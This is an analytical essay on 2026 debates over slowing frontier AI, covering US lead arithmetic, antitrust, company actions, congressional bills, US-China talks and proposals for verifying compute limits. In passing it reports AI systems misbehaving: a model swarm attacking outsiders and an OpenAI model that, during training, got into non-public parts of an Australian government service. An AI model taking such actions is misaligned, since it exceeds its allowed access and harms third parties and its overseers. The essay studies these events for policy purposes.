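Altman was vaguer, saying that AI would still progress rapidly but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Nobody could show that he had broken this promise, because OpenAI's speed without it can't be observed. A few days before the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had been a little more concrete. He wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

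### How far can the leader slow down?

Amodei argued that democracies acting without China can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. This limit can be calculated.

Suppose Chinese developers are L months behind and both sides have been advancing at the same speed. American companies now slow to a fraction f of that speed, and the Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so the Chinese companies draw level after

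L / (1 − f) months.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Anthropic has claimed that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading chip controls and from copying American models by training on their answers (distillation).

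| American speed | 3-month lead | 6.5-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 6.5 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Half speed | 6 months | 13 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 90% of full speed | 2.5 years | 5.4 years | 10 years | 20 years |

The table shows the time until the Chinese companies catch up. By then, the American companies will be exactly L months behind where they would otherwise have been, whatever speed they choose. A gentle slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay.

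Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, but his own limit allows about three months on Raschka's estimate and six or seven on Epoch AI's. He could have the full year or two only if the lead grew to what Anthropic hopes for, or if China slowed down as well. A company that wants to stay ahead while slowing down needs chip controls, which it wouldn't need just to slow down. This explains why Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, responded to the essay by asking the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

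Many of the essay's critics also got the arithmetic wrong in the other direction. In Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, the headline fits a long halt by one country. It doesn't fit a 10% reduction in speed, which would take two and a half years to use up even a three-month lead. (It would also buy only three months of extra safety research in that time.)

Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out that some of the people who warn that China will race ahead if the United States slows also complain that Chinese companies copy American models. If the copying is important enough, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. If d is the share of Chinese speed that comes from following the Americans, a lead of L lets the Americans delay for a total of L / (1 − d), rather than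 L, before China catches up. A full year's delay would require d to be at least 75% with a three-month lead, or about 46% with a lead of six and a half months. If Chinese companies only copied, they could never overtake the Americans. Nobody has measured d, though Anthropic's complaints about distillation imply that it is well above zero.

The estimates of L compare only models that the public can use, but American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. The estimates also vary by a factor of two depending on the skill, which is a reason to ask, as Bauschard (2026) does in *The Race to What?*, what the lead is in. He argues that a country with the best model may still be behind in robots, factories or energy, and that a gap matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

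Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, and fears Chinese military dominance if they avoid it. Bauschard's warning that a large American lead could convince Beijing it has little time left to act is harder to answer. The 12 to 24 months that would give safety researchers enough time would also strengthen the motive for a preventive attack.

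### Zuckerberg and Sacks

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He thought each company should make its own technology safe and could pause by itself if it was worried. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his main argument that people will not want to use agents that are "misaligned with them", so developers already have a strong reason to prevent this. Companies that cause harm can also expect to pay for it in court. He gave the example of Meta's model Muse, which the company had delayed for months without any agreement with its rivals (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of these companies, had gone further and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an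 industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

Zuckerberg is right about harms to customers. If an agent deletes its owner's files, the owner will switch to a competitor. In the Hugging Face incident, though, the swarm attacked outsiders. Courts can make a company pay for such damage only up to what the company owns, which would not cover the takeover of the internet that Amodei described. The Muse delay shows that a company can hold back one model on its own, but not that it would do so for a year while its rivals kept selling better ones.

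David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, objected because he suspected "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect the companies already leading it. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was a bid for favourable rules or an election stunt.

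Anthropic would benefit from some of what it asked for. Chinese developers undercut its prices with models that anyone can download, and stricter chip controls would hurt them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic has a financial need to remain one of a few sellers unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but still objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share offering on the way.

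Sacks's challenge is a useful test, but failing it would not prove bad faith. As in the stag hunt, each company may sincerely prefer a joint slowdown but be unwilling to slow down alone. The test is fairer when applied to steps that would do little to weaken a company's position, such as giving evaluators access.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes it hard for the companies to take the obvious step of agreeing on a pace among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks very much like one. Good intentions are a weak defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not forbid its members to compete on price even though it argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Anyone who thinks competition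 itself is dangerous has to persuade Congress to change the law.

Amodei had therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how they use the companies' own statements as evidence. They argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They also argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal in public, and they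 have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, which the 1978 ruling makes unnecessary.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, not just that four executives held similar opinions. The companies' best evidence against that claim may be how little they slowed down. Meta is not a defendant, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing, liability and competition, match the plaintiffs' argument.

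Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to organise safety talks without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

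The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies discuss. Jointly asking Congress for a law is fairly safe. As in Europe, an agreement on pace is riskier than joint safety research, but it is the part of Amodei's second step that would slow development. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### What the companies had done by December

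*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic that autumn. OpenAI had promised the same access. There is some evidence that such access makes a difference. In October METR, an American group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were still too limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

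OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Giving up a finished product while racing competitors was a bigger step than signing a letter. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Other releases continued, with Meta introducing Muse Wonder in October and Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced under the title *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing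 its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of whether a company has slowed down, because it can release many models while slowing its most dangerous research. But nobody outside the companies has produced evidence that capabilities grew more slowly after 12 September than before. The companies have met the part of Sacks's test that concerns evaluators, but not yet the part that concerns speed.

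Amodei wrote in his November essay that pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch. He defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices attractive to the rest. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices won them over, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works, but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to do it, which makes others race too.

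### The bills in Congress

In the same essay, Amodei outlined five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, because an industry that writes its own rules usually asks for a single weak national standard and protection from lawsuits.

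Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
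| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for what models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit the speed of a race. A company could comply with the MONITOR Act and still improve its models as fast as it liked inside its own laboratory, where recursive self-improvement would happen. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei's warning about the internet was for six to twelve months after September. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had earlier compared the slowness of the political system to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

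Congress may act sooner on chips. Amodei asked it to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in early December members were considering including stricter controls in the annual defence bill. If Congress passes the stricter controls but none of the three safety bills, it will have widened the American lead without requiring any company to use that lead for safety.

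### Who pays for frontier AI

Large technology companies fund much of frontier AI from their own profits. Google and Meta fund their own laboratories, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent computing power to the developers they invest in, so some of the money comes back to them as sales. These suppliers have more leverage than any other funder, because a developer can replace an investor within weeks but a data centre takes years to build. They also have the least reason to use that leverage, because a slower race means fewer customers for their chips and servers.

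Venture capital firms and other funds hold smaller stakes and want to sell them later at a higher price. They can refuse to join the next round of funding, which matters to a company that spends more than it earns. When money is plentiful, though, another fund replaces one that refuses, and a fund that cares about safety loses its influence by leaving.

Governments invest too. Qatar's state fund has put money into Anthropic, and an Abu Dhabi fund into OpenAI. In a July 2025 memo to staff, published by *Wired*, Amodei admitted that taking money from the Gulf had a real drawback, because the prospect of further investment would give those governments some soft power over Anthropic. Governments also have stronger tools than their shares, since they license chip exports, approve power stations and buy AI for their armies.

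Public shareholders were about to join them. Altman told *Fortune*, in an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay is mild evidence that he expected public shareholders to punish caution. It also disappointed investors and employees who had hoped to sell their shares. OpenAI still faces pressure from the private investors it depends on, who want growth, but that pressure is smaller and less public.

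Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October with a structure that leaves new shareholders almost no control, as *Fortune* described that month. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares. On nearly everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company they own carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

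This protects a decision to slow down, or to speed up, from shareholders who disagree. Investors could still put pressure on the company through its share price. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell them that it could compete for more than $30 trillion of revenue, and if a company has sold shares on that promise, announcing a year of slower progress will hurt its share price.

### Who has the power to slow a race?

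Executives can slow their own companies immediately, and their public position changed more than anyone else's in 2026. Amodei said he changed his mind after seeing a swarm attack strangers and models speed up their own development. Researchers had made the theoretical case for years without persuading him that a slowdown was practical. Fear of Congress may also have contributed. Berkowitz thought endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written by others. If so, executives will keep their promises only as long as the threat of harsher rules lasts.

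Staff have more power than their rank suggests, because few people can build these models and rival companies want to hire them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power to support a chief executive rather than to urge caution, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. Coxon left alone and had far more effect on the public than most internal protests have, though the Hugging Face incident had already made the public more receptive.

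It is hard to find an investor who was persuaded to favour restraint in 2026. The best-known changes of mind, such as Palihapitiya's, were away from restraint. Warnings about the cost of lawsuits and political backlash would probably persuade investors more than warnings about human extinction.

Only legislators can bind every American developer at once, which would remove the need for the companies to trust each other. Earlier in the decade, arguments that AGI was imminent and could give a decisive advantage helped persuade the Biden administration to compete harder with China. In the autumn of 2026 the pressure was for safety, but after three months it had produced drafts but no law.

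Voters influence AI policy slowly, through legislators, and seem to need little persuading that AI should have rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, while 9% preferred faster development. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so politicians who want to slow development and those who don't can both claim voters' support.

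Recent polling suggests that the American public does not share the AI laboratories' sense of urgency. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) used August surveys to compare the company's staff with the public. Among staff who answered, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Democrats gained control of the Senate in November, but there is no evidence that AI decided the result. The polls measure people's stated preferences but not whether they would vote based on them.

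## The United States and China negotiate, May to December 2026

Amodei could only ask for his third step, a deal with China, because no company can make one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about accidents, but neither agreed to limit what his country builds.

### The Beijing summit and the trade talks

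Relations were tense before the first meeting. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

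Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and declared that they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, since the Americans presented the summit as a set of practical deals and the Chinese presented it as a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had at least moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The American and Chinese specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

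Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then took charge of the AI talks for the United States, though he was not an obvious advocate of cooperation. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and called their talks on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*).

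China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held official talks about AI in Geneva in 2024, under the Biden administration. Moving the subject into the trade talks meant that Bessent and He handled it. Both have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly, which makes it easier to set up something simple like an emergency line. But they also bargain over tariffs, so either could hold back on AI safety to get a better deal on something else. The trade truce they negotiated lasts only until 10 January 2027.

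### One agreement, two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

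| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese government went on calling it AI. The wording matters little while the two sides are only talking, but it would matter in a treaty, because a promise to restrict "super intelligence" could apply to almost all AI systems or to almost none. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that may not exist yet, while the White House now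 uses nearly the same word for AI in general.

The American deadline, "by November", was also looser than "in November" because it allowed a meeting in October. Yonhap took the next exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, they had promised very little beyond what was already scheduled.

AI came seventh of eight items in the Chinese list. In the same document, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This promise may prove as useful as the dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

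### What the incident channel lacks

Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Reporters soon compared it to the 1963 hotline, but neither government has said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

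In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

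A warning helps only if the other side finds it credible. Suppose that Chinese officials trace an intrusion to an American data centre and see a 30% chance that it is deliberate. They believe the United States would always report a real accident, but would also disguise a share q of its deliberate attacks as accidents. After an American warning, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate becomes

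0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7).

The warning lowers their estimate from 30% to 18% if q is one half, and to 4% if q is one tenth. If they think the Americans would always lie, it does not change their estimate. A government can make its warnings more believable by sending them before the other side has noticed anything, since an attacker would rarely give up surprise. That requires speed, and here the comparison with the Cold War does not hold, because Khrushchev knew where he had sent his missiles, while an American official may not know what a company's model has done until the company finds out and calls Washington.

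Bessent described the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November, a week before he left for Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

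### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Two months earlier, in Washington, Xi had spoken of guarding against misuse. The new wording is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, though a single phrase in an official summary is weak evidence of a change in policy.

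BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported this agreement but gave no details of what the guardrails would require. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on guardrails. Until one of the governments publishes details, it is safer to assume that the presidents exchanged general remarks.

There is no public record of a separate AI session in November. The presidents did discuss AI, so they kept the promise as Yonhap interpreted it. Officials may have held a working-level session without publicizing it, but these governments do announce such meetings. For example, the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which took place by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

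There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two governments had agreed to establish, and neither has announced a test or a first message. The Soviet and American governments took about ten weeks to open their hotline after agreeing to it, so a channel agreed in late September might reasonably open in December.

The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the presidents are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. Neither government has announced an AI agreement to sign in Miami, and the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

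### Global rules and human control

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. In September, Kratsios had welcomed dialogue with China but written that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi wants to go beyond dialogue, and in July he had called for shared rules and technical standards for AI at a conference in Shanghai.

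These positions overlap. Trump objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but a bilateral agreement would not need one, just as the SALT agreements did not. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence when he met Xi.

Each president suspected a trick when the American companies appealed for a slowdown in September. Trump called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both sides softened their language within a couple of weeks. The same events had frightened the public in both countries and their main trading partners, and neither leader wanted to look indifferent, but it is hard to tell how much the danger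 itself moved them.

Self-interest would explain much of what both governments say in public. The United States leads in AI and has the most to lose from a common limit. China is behind, so rules that restrained the leader would help it catch up, and it gives up nothing by calling for human control while nobody proposes to check compliance. Hosting a regional summit also gave Xi a reason to look reasonable. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states. Chen thought both governments preferred to start with easier subjects such as agriculture, which could build trust for the harder ones.

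Both leaders may still be sincere. A government that feared losing control of AI would probably also want its rival to bear the burden of preventing it. Willingness to accept inspections would be better evidence of sincerity, since a government that wanted only propaganda would be reluctant to open its data centres. Neither president has publicly offered to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could obstruct even these.

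### The chip rule of 19 November

A new American export rule took effect on the day the presidents met. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

Earlier controls mostly restricted where chips could go, and left Chinese companies free to rent them abroad. A company in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Southeast Asia, train a model there on Nvidia chips it was not allowed to import, and bring the weights home. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to do this.

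Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If this halved the speed of progress at every Chinese developer, they would make six months' worth of progress in a year, and a three-month American lead would grow to nine months. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the rule allows licences, some companies have other chips, and companies can improve their models between major releases.

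A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, as Amodei wants, but the rule also gives China less reason to trust American negotiators. Chinese officials can fairly ask whether the Americans want to make AI safer or just want to win, and Bessent's speeches suggest that they want both. Neither government has proposed it, but the United States could relax the controls by licensing chips in return for verified limits on their use. For example, a Chinese company could train its models in a monitored data centre in a third country, which would give the company computing power and let American officials see how it was using the chips.

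### Other countries

China and the United States mainly restated their positions at the United Nations in September. Trump told the General Assembly that AI was now "super intelligence", and the Chinese vice president, Han Zheng, called for a "people-centered approach".

Most other members want the UN itself to do more. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to every country. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. More than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others had asked for something stronger in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented at the General Assembly in September 2025. It called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow,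 but with less than a month left they have not done so.

The panel can only advise, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone, but a few countries have power that does not depend on UN votes. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need. Any of these three governments could seriously disrupt a race, but all of them depend on the United States for protection and have so far used their position mainly to help enforce American controls. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, could let inspectors in or keep them out.

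### What a binding limit would need

The dialogue does not commit either country to anything the other would need to check. A binding limit on AI would require each government to be able to count the other's chips, inspect its data centres, find out how the chips have been used, and respond to any breach it finds.

| Task | What exists in December 2026 | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Export licences, makers' sales records, optional software that estimates a chip's location | A register that both countries accept, or any count of chips made in China |
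| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images; outside evaluators at some American companies | A right for either country to inspect the other's sites |
| Checking training runs | Methods that work on paper or in the laboratory | Monitoring equipment that both governments trust |
| Punishing a breach | Sanctions and export controls | An agreed way to decide that a breach has happened |

Outside evaluators invited by a company are still very different from foreign inspectors, but both governments can learn from them what inspection involves.

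*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) found that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, even assuming that they would try to cheat. Most of the remaining work is engineering, which takes time and money and would have to be finished before diplomats could use the results.

Chips are the natural place to start because advanced models need thousands of them and very few factories can make them, but some are already unaccounted for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

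That would be enough for a serious secret project. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit in these calculations, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, in three weeks they could carry out 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4. They would also draw around 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, so there would be a good chance of finding them with satellites and records of electricity use. A cheat could hide the chips by spreading them over many sites, but training would then be slower.

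Software can help locate a chip by timing its replies. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server within ten milliseconds, the signal has had at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia built such software in 2025 but made it optional for customers. Chinese-made chips are harder to track, because outsiders cannot count them without access to the factories.

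Inspectors would need to leave equipment in data centres to keep a record between visits. Inspecting a data centre once or twice a year would not be enough, because a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Arms-control inspectors could wait months between visits because missiles take a long time to build.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips and two use separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting staff who report a secret project. With six methods, each can be imperfect. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of the time.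 In reality some would fail together, since a government able to frighten its engineers into silence may also be able to tamper with the equipment.

**Checking a training run** means confirming that the chips did what their owner declared, without giving the inspector a copy of the model. This is the old inspection problem in a new form, because a copied model is worth far more to a rival than the location of a missile base. One proposed method works roughly like this:

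1. The developer declares the program, the data and the settings for each run.
2. During the run, the chips or devices attached to them record digital fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but any later change to the saved copy would produce a different one.
3. The inspector picks a few stretches of the run at random.
4. A small, sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats those stretches and compares the results with the fingerprints.

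The inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly diverts 1% of its chips, a sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so about 460 chips are enough for a 99% chance, however large the data centre is. Yonadav Shavit worked out this sort of sampling in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works only if nobody can hide or fake a chip's record. Large computers also rarely repeat a long calculation exactly, because rounding differences build up. The inspector therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that tolerance.

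These measures are better suited to training than to recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried Amodei most in 2026. Thousands of copies of a finished model may do AI research without carrying out a large training run. To enforce a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, an inspector would need to know what the copies were working on, which is what a company most wants to keep secret.

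### A full treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. Its complete draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for training GPT-4, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

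Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, so someone cheating with a set just below the threshold would need five years to reach the banned number of operations. Someone who secretly linked many small sets could reach it much faster, so the threshold would make cheating slow and awkward but not impossible.

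A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. The paper's range of five to fourteen months per halving gives three to eight years, and AI systems that do research could shorten that time. The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the ban harder to verify.

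The research ban is the hardest part to accept. Governments can count chips without restricting what anyone studies, but to enforce a research ban they would have to decide which ideas scientists may work on, and then monitor the scientists. A dictatorship would find this easier than a democracy, and might welcome an excuse to do it. But without a research ban, the limit on chips would delay superintelligence by only a few years. Someone who expects researchers to learn how to control superintelligence in that time could reasonably settle for the weaker treaty.

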